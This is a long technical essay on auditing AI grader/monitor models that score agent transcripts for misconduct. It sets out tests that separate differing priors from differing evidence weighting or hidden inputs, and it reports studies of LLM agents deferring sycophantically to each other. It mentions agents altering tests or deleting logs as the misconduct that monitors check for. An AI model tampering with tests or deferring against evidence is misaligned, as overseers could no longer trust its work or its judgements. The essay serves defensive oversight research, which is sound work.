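Two graders that keep scoring the same transcripts differently may have different priors, or they may weigh the same evidence differently. Telling both graders how common the event is may remove a difference in priors, but a difference in how they read the evidence will persist until someone finds which evidence they weigh differently. An auditor can often tell these causes apart by comparing the scores as log-odds.

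### The log-odds test

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the event is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is false. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. In logarithms,

log-odds of the score = log-odds of the prior + log of the likelihood ratio.

Graders that read a transcript the same way assign it the same likelihood ratio. If the auditor subtracts A's log-odds from B's, the likelihood ratio cancels, leaving only the difference between their prior log-odds, which is the same on every case.

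Suppose A has a prior of 1% and B a prior of 10%.

| Likelihood ratio | A's score | B's score | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 2.40 |

B's odds are always 11 times A's, so their log odds always differ by 2.40, the natural logarithm of 11. Their probabilities, however, nearly match when the evidence is absent or overwhelming and differ widely in between, so an auditor who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the graders read moderate evidence differently.

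The auditor plots B's log-odds against A's and fits a straight line. If the graders differ only in their priors, the line has a slope of one and its intercept is the difference between their prior log-odds. The auditor can check the intercept by asking each grader for a score based on a description of the pool, before it sees any transcript. Those two scores should also differ by 2.40 in log-odds.

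A slope other than one means that one grader moves further than the other on the same evidence. Suppose both have a prior of 10%, but B counts every piece of evidence twice. On a transcript with a likelihood ratio of 10, A gives a score of 0.53 and B gives 0.92. On one with a ratio of 1/10, A gives 0.011 and B gives 0.001. B therefore gives higher scores than A to suspicious transcripts and lower scores to innocent ones, and the slope is 2. The intercept is then 2.2, although the priors are equal, so it measures a difference in priors only when the slope is one. We can't tell from the slope whether B is overweighting the evidence or A is underweighting it without comparing their scores with actual outcomes.

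Even with a slope of one, the points may scatter around the line, partly because each grader's log-odds vary between runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each grader, noise alone would give the gap between single runs a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 across cases. If the observed variance is 1.44, the remaining 0.94 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.97. After allowing for the constant, the graders' likelihood ratios on a typical case would then differ by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction.

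Scatter of this size suggests that the graders weigh particular pieces of evidence differently. One may treat a deleted log file as damning and the other as routine tidying. The auditor can look for such evidence by checking whether the gap is larger on transcripts that contain it. A gap that is constant within each type of task but differs between types looks more like a difference in priors, with one grader expecting more misconduct in, say, database work. If the auditor is not certain that the inputs were identical, a hidden input could also explain the disagreement.

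The test needs cases where the strength of the evidence varies. If every transcript is about equally suspicious, any difference in how the graders read the evidence will look like a constant offset, just as a difference in priors would. The test also misses errors that the graders share. If both give a deleted file ten times its proper weight, their judgements will still fall exactly on the line.

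### Noise and scores near 0 or 1

Run noise in A's log-odds flattens the fitted line. Suppose that, without this noise, A's log-odds would have a standard deviation of 2 across cases, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary regression then multiplies the true slope by 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, so two graders that read the evidence identically get a fitted slope of 0.8 instead of 1. The noise also changes the intercept. If A's log-odds average −2 and B's average 2.4 higher, the fitted intercept for these graders is 2.0 instead of 2.4.

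If the regression is reversed and both graders are equally noisy, the slope of A on B is also 0.8. Taken at face value, the two slopes would mean that each grader moves less than the other, which is impossible. Apart from sampling error, the true slope lies between the slope of B on A and the reciprocal of the slope of A on B, here between 0.8 and 1.25. If B really counted all evidence twice, the range would be 1.6 to 2.1, which excludes a slope of 1. Averaging several runs of each grader narrows the range. With four runs each, the slope of 0.8 rises to 0.94.

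Scores near 0 or 1 cause more trouble because the log-odds scale stretches the differences between them. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. A score rounded to 0.99 could have been anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, a range of 1.1 in log-odds. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds.

A ceiling on scores can look like a difference in reading. On a transcript with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, A should score 0.990 and B 0.999. If neither grader goes above 0.99, the gap of 2.40 disappears on that transcript, and the line bends at the top. In monitoring, the same problem at the bottom of the scale probably matters more, because most transcripts are innocent. With a likelihood ratio of 1/10, A's score is 0.001, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimals.

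Asking for answers in the form "1 in 2,000" avoids some of this rounding. If a log already contains rounded scores, the auditor can treat 0.00 as "below 0.005" and use a regression method for values known only to lie within a range. Deleting the extreme cases is less safe because, among transcripts on which B should score close to the ceiling, it keeps those where noise lowered B's score, which makes the gap between the graders look too small.

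### Comparing revisions

An auditor can also remove the effect of the prior by comparing how the graders revise their scores. Both graders score a transcript, receive the same additional page, and score the transcript again. The change in a grader's log-odds is the log likelihood ratio it assigns to the new page, given the evidence it had already seen. If the graders in the table start with no evidence and then see a page with a likelihood ratio of 50, A rises by 33 percentage points and B by 75, but both rise by 3.91 in log-odds. If the graders read new pages alike, a plot of B's log-odds revisions against A's is a line through the origin with a slope of one.

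Comparing revisions also removes differences that the log-odds test leaves in place, such as priors that vary by type of task. It even removes the effect of a hidden input, provided that input is independent of the new page given the truth about the event. If the input and the page are still related given the truth, equally good readers can revise in opposite directions. Suppose the new page shows that all the tests passed. A grader that knows nothing about the code will think tampering less likely, but one that has seen a document proving the code faulty will think it more likely, because faulty code should have failed. A difference in revisions is therefore clear evidence of different readings only when the graders had the same inputs before the new page.

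The best-known test of this kind comes from finance. Most models of trading in the 1990s assumed that investors interpret a public announcement identically. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, argued that trading volumes around announcements did not fit this assumption. They then tested the underlying model of belief revision directly on brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts and concluded that the revisions seemed inconsistent with analysts interpreting announcements identically.

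In a simple learning model, a new point forecast is a weighted average of the old forecast and the value that an announcement points to. Suppose one analyst forecasts earnings of $2 a share and another $3. If both think the announcement points to $4, both raise their forecasts, and if both think it points to $1, both cut them. If both think it points to $2.50, the first raises and the second cuts. No single value could make the first cut and the second raise, whatever weight each gives to the news. Similarly, two graders giving probability scores must revise in the same direction if they had the same earlier inputs and read a page the same way, whatever their priors. An auditor can check the directions even when the scores are badly calibrated, as long as each grader's score rises whenever its posterior does.

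Later work also rejected the assumption that people interpret the same information identically. Kandel and Zilberfarb (1999), in *Differential interpretation of information in inflation forecasts*, used a survey of Israeli business executives and treated a major change in the country's inflation regime in 1985 as a natural experiment in how people form new beliefs. *Differential Interpretation of Public Information* developed a likelihood-ratio test within a Bayesian learning model to separate differences in interpretation from differences in priors, and found significant differences in interpretation among financial analysts. If professional forecasters interpret the same news differently, then differing interpretations by two AI graders are ordinary and don't indicate a leak.

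An LLM grader may change its answer simply because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when it was shown its earlier answer and asked to answer again, and 16.7% when it was explicitly asked to reconsider. Separate runs of the original prompt disagreed in 22.4% of pairs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. An auditor therefore needs a control in which each grader answers again, under the same wording, without the new page. Subtracting the average change in the control from the average change with the page removes the effect of the request.

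The new page should be moderately strong evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* points out that two people with different priors both expect a fully informative experiment to end their disagreement. A signed confession, for example, would take both graders' probabilities close to 1, where rounding hides how far each moved.

### Graders that exchange scores

Graders can also revise after hearing each other's scores. Suppose A, with a prior of 1%, sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 and scores 0.34. B, with a prior of 10%, sees separate evidence with a ratio of 20 and scores 0.69. The two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and each grader knows the other's prior. Each can therefore work out the other's likelihood ratio from the score and multiply it by their own to get 1,000, which moves A to 0.91 and B to 0.99. Further exchanges would not change either score. With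 a shared prior of 10%, both would have reached 0.99, and Aumann's theorem implies that graders with any shared prior must have equal scores once those scores are common knowledge.

A real log contains the scores but not what each grader knew about the other. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, asked what one can infer from the scores alone. In their model, two agents simultaneously and truthfully tell each other their probabilities for a fixed event, update, and repeat the exchange without end.

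Their analysis starts with one agent. A monologue is the sequence of probabilities that a single agent gives to the event as it learns more. Di Tillio and colleagues measure how much a sequence *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub>, … fluctuates by its ratio variation,

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max{ *p*<sub>*k*+1</sub>/*p<sub>k</sub>* − 1, (1 − *p*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)/(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*) − 1 }.

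Each term is the proportional increase in the probability of the event or of its opposite, whichever became more likely. A move from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.2, and so does a move from 0.5 to 0.4. A move from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 1, because the probability of the event has doubled.

An agent's score can rise by a large proportion only if the agent learns something it thought unlikely. Let *a<sub>k</sub>* be the prior probability of everything the agent has learned by step *k*. The prior probability that all of this holds and the event is also true is *p<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>*. Learning more cannot increase it, so *p*<sub>*k*+1</sub>*a*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≤ *p<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>*. To double its score, then, an agent must learn something it thought at most 50% likely. If the ratio variation is infinite, the prior probability of the agent's whole experience is zero. Di Tillio and colleagues call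 a monologue positive if that probability is above zero. They prove that a sequence strictly between 0 and 1 is a positive monologue exactly when its ratio variation is finite.

The sequence 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, … fails because every step adds 1 to its ratio variation. A convergent sequence can also fail. The sequence 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.025, 0.05, … approaches 0 and its absolute changes have a finite sum, but its ratio variation is infinite because the score doubles at every other step.

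With two agents, the test uses selections, each of which takes one of the two scores from every round, for example A's in odd rounds and B's in even rounds. Agents with a common prior differ only in their information, so a mixed record of their scores should look like one agent learning over time. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that if a positive dialogue comes from a common prior, every selection from it is a positive monologue. The converse holds if the scores also stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. There are infinitely many selections, but if each agent's own sequence is a positive monologue and keeps that distance, it is enough to check that the gaps between the two scores have a finite sum.

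One of their examples shows that two sequences can each be reasonable alone but together be inconsistent with a common prior. A's scores fall through 0.50, 0.42 and 0.38, B's later scores rise through 0.17, 0.22 and 0.24, and both continue towards 0.31. Each sequence is a positive monologue. But the selection that alternates between them moves by 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5 and so on, and the sum of these steps is infinite. The agents therefore approach agreement too slowly to share a prior, though the two sequences could form a valid dialogue if the priors were allowed to differ.

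The criterion can only rule out a common prior, because agents with different priors can also produce a pair of sequences that passes.

### Evidence from many exchanges

Every log is finite, so the sum of its gaps is finite too. Di Tillio and colleagues note that every finite part of a dialogue is therefore consistent with a common prior, provided the scores are strictly between 0 and 1. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) likewise conclude in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context. They had proved in 1982 that agents can each repeat their own number round after round and agree only in the last round.

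Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are an exception, since an agent that is certain can never change its probability. In practice this rarely helps, because an LLM that answers 1.00 may only have rounded up.

Agreement can also take a long time. According to *Agreeing to disagree politically*, Bayesian agents whose only new information is each other's messages will, with high probability, agree within ε after about 1/ε² messages. For ε = 0.05, that is roughly 400 messages. If two monitors still differ after three rounds, their disagreement gives the auditor almost no evidence about their priors.

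Many short exchanges are more informative, because a history that is possible on one case may be too improbable to occur often. Suppose two graders take turns stating their scores on 1,000 transcripts, and on 400 of them A says 2/3 and B says 1/3 in each of two rounds. If both are calibrated to one shared prior, the event is false in a third of the cases on which A first says 2/3. It is false in two thirds of those on which B then replies 1/3, so B can give that reply on at most half of the cases on which A said 2/3. By the same reasoning, A can return to 2/3 on at most half of the remaining cases, and B can repeat 1/3 on at most half of those. At most one case in eight, or about 125 in 1,000, can therefore follow this pattern. Because it occurred on 400, the graders cannot both be calibrated to one shared prior.

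A more general test is whether one agent can predict the direction of the other's reply. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that agents with a common prior cannot publicly predict whether another agent's future estimate will be above or below their own. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, illustrate this with two witnesses who estimate the age of a car. John says six years, and Mary, after hearing him, says three. If both are rational and share a prior, Mary's best public estimate of what John will say next is also three. Real people in her position can usually predict that John will say more than three, and Cowen and Hanson cite laboratory experiments with the same result.

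An auditor can apply this to graders that speak in turn. Suppose A scores 200 transcripts at 0.7, and B, after hearing A's scores, gives each one 0.5. Under a shared prior, A's next scores should average 0.5. If they average 0.6, A is predictably staying above B's score, and the test rejects a shared prior. The graders must speak in turn because if they speak at once, one saying 0.7 and the other 0.3, both can predictably and rationally move to 0.5.

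A rejection may mean that the priors differ, or that A gives too little weight to what B reports. The gap between the graders' final scores, measured in log-odds, can help to distinguish these. In the example with priors of 1% and 10%, the final gap is always 2.40, however far apart the graders began. If A instead gives too little weight to B's reports, the final gap will be larger when their first scores were further apart.

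Older results by Morris, Feinberg and Samet, cited by Di Tillio and colleagues, show that agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a zero-sum bet on the state of the world for which it is common knowledge that each agent expects to gain. If grader A's prior is 1% and grader B's is 10%, such a bet is easy to find before either has seen any evidence. B pays A five cents for a promise of one dollar if the event is true, so B expects to gain five cents and A expects to gain four. Once the graders have private evidence, finding such a bet, or proving that none exists, requires knowing what each would believe in every possible state, including what it would think the other believes. A log of scores doesn't contain this information, though a more limited betting argument works for joint distributions of scores.

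### Disagreement that is not about information

Bayesian theory assumes that agents calculate their posteriors exactly, which no grader does. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considers agents that share a prior and want to be Bayesians but lack the computing power, so their estimates contain errors that may vary between situations. He argues that if such agents knowingly disagree, their disagreement is not fundamentally about information.

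The argument treats each estimate as the sum of the exact Bayesian estimate and an error. Suppose A and B are mutually aware that A's estimate is at least 0.1 above B's. Across all the situations in which they would be aware of this, their exact Bayesian estimates have the same average, because with a common prior both must average to the prior probability of the event within that set of situations. A's average error must therefore exceed B's by at least 0.1. If each believes that its own average error is zero, A must think that B's is −0.1 or lower, while B thinks it is zero. B's average error is a fixed number, the same in every state of the world. No private document bears on it, so they can disagree only about how to calculate it.

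Hanson's *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, which gives an earlier version of the argument, compares this to two people who have the same facts about a gold coin but estimate its value differently because they use different approximations of π. Each knows which approximation the other uses, and neither wants to calculate further.

Hanson's argument applies only after agents have exchanged judgements, and only if they know they make errors and correct for any bias they can see in themselves. When graders score cases separately, neither has access to the other's judgements, so their disagreement may come entirely from a hidden input. Even after an exchange, LLM graders may not meet the condition about errors and bias, because many of them are overconfident. Different priors also remain a possible explanation, since Hanson assumes that the agents share a prior.

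When outcomes are known, an auditor can measure the graders' errors directly. Suppose two graders still disagree on 200 transcripts after an exchange. A's probabilities average 0.80 and B's average 0.60, and the event occurred in 62% of the transcripts. A's average error is about 0.18 and B's is about −0.02, so the auditor should first examine how A reads transcripts.

### Agreement by deference

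In tests based on exchanged scores, quick agreement counts in favour of a shared prior. But a grader that copies its partner agrees at once. The gaps between their scores then have a finite sum, no stalemate occurs, and the copied score is exactly what the partner would have predicted. All of these tests can therefore miss a difference in priors when one grader copies the other.

Copying can be detected when the graders hold different evidence. In the earlier example of two independent signals, each right 70% of the time, one grader sees the transcript and the other sees the agent's notes. When both first score 0.7, a Bayesian pair moves up to 0.845, and when both score 0.3, it moves down to 0.155. The signals match in 58% of cases, and in those cases the agreed score should lie outside the range of the first two scores. A grader that copies its partner or averages the two scores never leaves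 that range. This check does not work when the inputs are identical, because the graders then have little to learn from each other except that one of them may have made a mistake.

Research on debates between LLM agents suggests that they often defer to each other. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed their answer in 37% of the pairs, so many changes that look like a response to other agents would have happened anyway. In 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer, it switched to another agent's answer when shown only the others' answers, without their reasons.

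Switching in response to a bare answer can be reasonable. An agent that makes random errors should give some weight to its copies' answers, just as Mary should give weight to John's estimate. Of the 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The switching did carry some information. After adjusting for how many others supported the agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents adopted a correct answer, where one was available, in 33% of cases and abandoned a correct answer in about 24%.

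The number of agents on each side had a large effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to choose what the four other agents appeared to say. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. An auditor who adds monitors to a discussion may therefore produce agreement simply because more monitors take one side. Letting the agents read each other's reasoning did not improve the group's decision. Across all 4,900 questions in the sample, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had exchanged their reasoning or reconsidered alone.

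These figures come from an older model answering questions, and the rates vary widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The auditor will have to measure the rate again for a pair of monitors.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others regardless of merit, in systems with both debating agents and judges. It found that sycophancy tends to end disagreement before the agents reach a correct conclusion, and that the debates were less accurate than single agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes three separate ways communication makes reasoning worse: conformity, fragility to added context, and failures in the mechanism for reaching consensus. Which one dominates depends on the model, so a drop in accuracy after a discussion is not enough to establish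 deference.

More direct evidence comes from inside the models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines whether an agent that gives up a correct answer to join the majority has changed its mind or only its stated answer. The researchers first tried to read the agent's preferred answer from its internal activations. They checked this method on cases in which a coordinator had told the agent which letter to report, so the agent's own answer was known to differ from the one it reported. In 1,000 cases, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first. They therefore looked for the premise behind the answer, an intermediate fact they call the bridge.

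In three of the four models, agents that had given in to the majority still represented their original bridge, along with the one behind the majority's answer. In a pre-registered follow-up, the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer so that the agent could not read the bridge back from it. Agents in all four models then represented the original bridge. This suggests that agents can agree on an answer while reading the question differently. It does not prove that they privately kept their first opinion, because a model can represent a premise without accepting it.

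An auditor who wants to test priors should collect each grader's scores before any discussion and run the log-odds and revision tests on those scores. If the graders must exchange scores, the auditor can measure deference by sometimes replacing the partner's score with a random number and telling the grader that it is random. The number contains no information about the case, so any movement towards it, beyond what happens when the grader is asked again without it, is deference.

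## Detecting inputs that only one grader sees

A grader with a hidden input can tell apart cases that look identical in the record. If the record contains only the transcript but grader B has also read the agent's private notes, B may score two matching transcripts differently and be right about both. An auditor who knows the outcomes can check directly whether B correctly separates such cases. Without outcomes, the auditor can check whether B's scores relate to A's as a better-informed grader's should, or rerun both graders while controlling what each one sees.

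### A test that uses outcomes

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, a procedure for testing whether human experts use information that an algorithm lacks. Let *X* be the recorded inputs, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's judgement. The null hypothesis is that *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*, meaning that the judgement adds no information about the outcome beyond what the recorded inputs provide. The test has four steps.

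1. Choose *L* separate pairs of cases whose recorded inputs are equal, or as close as possible.
2. Compute the loss of the actual judgements on these cases, such as the share that are wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, leaving the outcomes in place, and compute the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 *K* times. The p-value is the share of swapped datasets with a lower loss than the real one, counting ties as lower half the time and adding 1/(*K* + 1).

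If two cases have identical records and the grader sees only the record, chance alone determines which case gets which judgement, so swapping the judgements doesn't change the loss on average. A grader with more relevant information will tend to give each case the judgement that fits its outcome, so swaps will tend to raise the loss. When judgements and outcomes are both yes or no, a swap changes the loss only if the two cases differ in both. The test then depends on the few pairs that do, much as McNemar's test depends on discordant cases.

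Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The judgement was the emergency physician's decision to hospitalise or discharge the patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned within 30 days of being sent home. The recorded inputs were the nine patient characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk.

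| Pairs | p-value | Swaps that lower the loss | Swaps that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 1 | 5 |
| 250 | 0.003 | 1 | 12 |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 2 | 21 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 2 | 42 |
| 1,808 | below 0.001 | 4 | 66 |

The paired patients matched exactly on all nine inputs, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row. With 250 pairs, only 13 were informative, and 12 of them favoured the physicians. If each informative pair were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 12 or more favouring the physicians would be 14/8,192, or about 0.002. The physicians therefore seem to have used information beyond the nine inputs. For example, they may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

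The physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while the score was right for 79% at its best threshold. Much of this gap reflects the physicians' caution. They hospitalised 86% of patients and missed about 1% of those who needed care, whereas the score at its best threshold missed 27%. At a threshold that hospitalised 88%, the score was right for only 53%. Accuracy is a poor guide to hidden inputs, because a grader can have extra information and use it badly. In a simulation by Alur and colleagues, an expert with a private signal had twice the squared error of an algorithm without it, yet ExpertTest still detected the signal in 94% of simulated datasets. When they added the signal to the recorded inputs, the test reported hidden information in only 3%.

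The test assumes that judgements do not affect outcomes, which is doubtful in a hospital. Only hospitalised patients can receive urgent hospital treatment, so hospitalisation may itself make a recorded adverse outcome more likely. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment, which reduces the problem. A monitor's flags can also affect recorded outcomes if they prompt the investigations that uncover misconduct. Flags and recorded outcomes will then be related even without any hidden input.

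### False alarms from imperfect matches

When paired inputs differ, a grader can have good reason to judge the two cases differently, and swapping its judgements will raise the loss even if it has no hidden input. Under the null hypothesis, two identical cases are equally likely to have received their judgements in either order. For cases that are merely similar, the probability may differ from 1/2. If it never differs by more than ε, Alur and colleagues prove that the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most

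α + [1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*L*</sup>] + 1/(*K* + 1).

The middle term grows quickly with the number of pairs. For 100 pairs, it is 0.095 if ε is 0.001 and 0.63 if ε is 0.01. This is an upper bound, but the actual error rate can also be high. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three numerical inputs and no hidden information. When they put every case into a pair, the test rejected the true null hypothesis every time.

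Using fewer, closer pairs reduces false alarms but also reduces power. In another simulation with 150 exactly matched pairs, the test had 80% power to detect a grader that put the two judgements in the right order 60% of the time. With 25 pairs, the grader had to order them correctly about 75% of the time for the test to have the same power. Every pair in that simulation contained one true and one false case, but such pairs are rare in a monitoring log. If misconduct occurs in 2% of transcripts, an auditor can expect at most about 10 of 250 pairs to differ in outcome, and a pair counts only if the verdicts also differ.

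### Matching long texts

Two agent transcripts almost never match word for word. An auditor could pair them by a few recorded features, such as the type of task and the number of files changed, but any monitor that reads the full transcript has more information than those features contain, and the test will tend to reject for that reason alone. Pairing by an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents a text, keeps more of the information but makes close matches hard to find. With *d* numerical inputs, the distance between paired cases shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> as the number of cases *n* grows. Even with nine inputs, halving the distance takes about 512 times as many cases. Two transcripts can also be nearly identical except for the one line in which the agent altered a test.

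Even with exact matches, ExpertTest can detect a hidden input only when the recorded inputs leave the outcome uncertain. If the transcript determines whether misconduct occurred, two identical transcripts have the same outcome, so swapping their judgements cannot change the loss.

Pairing cases that received the same score from grader A is much easier. The test then checks whether B's judgement adds information to A's score, a special case that Alur and colleagues discuss. They paired patients with equal Glasgow-Blatchford scores and got a similar result. With 250 pairs, 11 swaps raised the loss and 2 lowered it.

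But pairing cases on A's score also leads to rejection when B reads the same input better. Suppose both graders see the transcript and the notes in the two-signal example, but A ignores the notes. Among the cases that A scores 0.7, B scores some 0.845 and others 0.5, and the outcomes match B's scores. The test rejects even though both graders had the same inputs. In the hospital study, matching on all nine inputs rules out that the physicians just weighed those inputs better than the score does. They might still have used exact laboratory values, which the score rounds into bands. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact values, swaps raised the loss in 13 of 250 pairs and lowered it in 2, though none of the pairs matched perfectly.

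The auditor learns more by running the test in both directions. If B has all of A's information and more, B's score improves predictions based on A's score, but A's score doesn't improve predictions based on B's. In the two-signal example, when B scores 0.5, the event is true half the time whether A scores 0.7 or 0.3. If each score improves predictions based on the other, each grader has evidence that the other lacks or fails to use.

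### A regression that needs no outcomes

Suppose B sees everything that A sees and possibly more, and both are calibrated with the same prior. Let *S* be A's inputs and *T* whatever else B sees. A's score is P(event | *S*), and B's is P(event | *S*, *T*). Averaging B's score over all the values *T* might take, given *S*, gives back P(event | *S*). Among the cases that A scores *x*, B's scores therefore average *x*:

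E[*B* | *A* = *x*] = *x*.

A regression of B's scores on A's should then have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. B's extra movement is also uncorrelated with A's score, so

Var(*B*) = Var(*A*) + E[(*B* − *A*)²],

and B's variance is at least as large as A's.

In the two-signal example, the notes agree with the transcript in 58% of cases, so when A scores 0.7, B averages 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70. The table compares this with other situations in which A reads the transcript correctly.

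| Grader B | Slope of B on A | Slope of A on B | Variance of A | Variance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only, read correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Transcript and notes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Notes only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Transcript only, log-odds doubled | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| Transcript only, plus or minus 0.17 at random | 1 | 0.58 | 0.040 | 0.069 |

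The second and last rows are identical to the precision shown. A grader that adds random noise to A's score passes the test just as a better-informed one does. The auditor can tell the two graders apart by running B again, because noise changes between runs while the effect of the notes largely persists. The auditor can also compare scores with outcomes, since the event occurs in 84.5% of the cases that the informed grader scores 0.845, but in only 70% of those that the noisy grader scores 0.87.

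The regression must use probabilities, not log-odds. In log-odds, A's score of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and B's average on the same cases is 0.98, so the slope is 1.16. An auditor who ran only the log-odds test might conclude that B overweights the transcript, when B has in fact read the notes. Noise in A's scores flattens the line on either scale, so averaging several runs again helps.

Economists use the same reasoning to test forecasts. A forecaster who predicts next year's inflation in January and again in June should have more information in June. Patton and Timmermann (2011) show in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* that a regression of the later forecast on the earlier one should therefore have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. This test doesn't require knowing what inflation turned out to be. The later forecasts should also vary more than the earlier ones.

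Using the better-informed forecast in place of the outcome can make the test more powerful, because the forecast is less noisy. In the two-signal example, the outcome has a variance of 0.21 around A's score, while B's score has a variance of 0.029, so a regression on outcomes would need about seven times as many cases to estimate the slope equally precisely. In one of Patton and Timmermann's simulations, earlier forecasts contained more noise and the latest contained none. A regression test detected the fault in 53% to 66% of samples when it used the latest forecast as its target. When it used the actual values, it detected the fault in only 9% to 11%, no better than the test's nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

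Patton and Timmermann stress that tests that don't use outcomes check only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Perfect forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the real one would pass. Similarly, if A and B both move their scores halfway towards 0.5, they are no longer calibrated, but the slope stays at one and the order of the variances doesn't change.

The variance comparison is weaker than the regression for two graders, because a slope of exactly one implies that B's variance is at least A's. But it does not require matched scores, so the auditor can use it when case identifiers are missing or when each grader judged a different random sample from the same pool. It can also detect a grader that ignores evidence. In the two-signal example, a grader that always answers 0.5 is calibrated, but its variance is zero, so it cannot be using everything that A uses.

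A slope other than one is harder to interpret. B may lack some of A's inputs, the priors may differ, or either grader may be miscalibrated. If A doubles its log-odds while B correctly reads both signals, the slope is 0.58, although B sees everything A sees. Professional forecasters also fail these tests. Patton and Timmermann examined Federal Reserve forecasts of economic growth and two measures of inflation from 1981 to 2000, and their combined test rejected rationality for all three. For one measure of inflation, the earlier forecasts varied more than the later ones, although the forecasters presumably still had their earlier information.

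Language models show a similar failure when they reason at length. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, regressed the change in a model's stated belief on its initial belief. A Bayesian's changes should be unpredictable, so the coefficient should be zero, which is equivalent to a slope of one when the final belief is regressed on the first. Positive coefficients were widespread across forecasting questions, disputed value questions and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper, meaning that the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The researchers used another model to estimate these beliefs from the text, which may have introduced errors, though they report consistent results with several such judges. An auditor who finds a slope above one should therefore measure each grader's calibration before drawing conclusions about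 its inputs.

### Rerunning graders and crossing their inputs

Experiments are possible with AI graders because a grader can judge a case afresh with any chosen set of inputs, whereas a physician cannot forget a conversation with a patient and decide again.

The simplest version needs only the recorded inputs. Alur and colleagues explain that they swap judgements between similar cases because drawing new ones from the expert's own distribution would require a model of it. With an AI grader, the auditor can draw new judgements by running B again on the recorded inputs. Suppose the auditor makes four new runs on each of 200 cases. If the record is complete, the logged score and the four new scores are draws from the same distribution, so the logged score should be farthest from the average of the five in about a fifth of the cases, or 40. If it is farthest in 70, chance is not a plausible explanation.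 This test needs neither outcomes nor calibration, and it works on long texts because each case serves as its own match. But it requires the same model, instructions and settings as the original run. If the developer has since updated the model, the new scores may differ for that reason.

If the auditor has the suspected input, both graders can judge each case with and without it. Suppose A originally saw only the transcript and B also saw the notes. The four conditions might give these scores on one case, with log-odds in brackets.

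| | Transcript only | Transcript and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.30 (−0.85) | 0.60 (0.41) |
| Grader B | 0.40 (−0.41) | 0.85 (1.73) |

The log contains scores of 0.30 from A and 0.85 from B, a gap of 2.58 in log-odds. The notes raise B's log-odds by 2.14 and A's by 1.25. The graders differ by 0.44 when both see only the transcript and by 1.33 when both also see the notes. The auditor can divide the gap by starting from A's original score and changing either the input or the grader first. The two orders give different answers because the notes raise B's log-odds more than A's. Averaging them attributes 1.70 of the gap, about two thirds, to the notes and 0.89 to the graders. If B's greater sensitivity to the notes is itself the concern, the auditor should report it separately.

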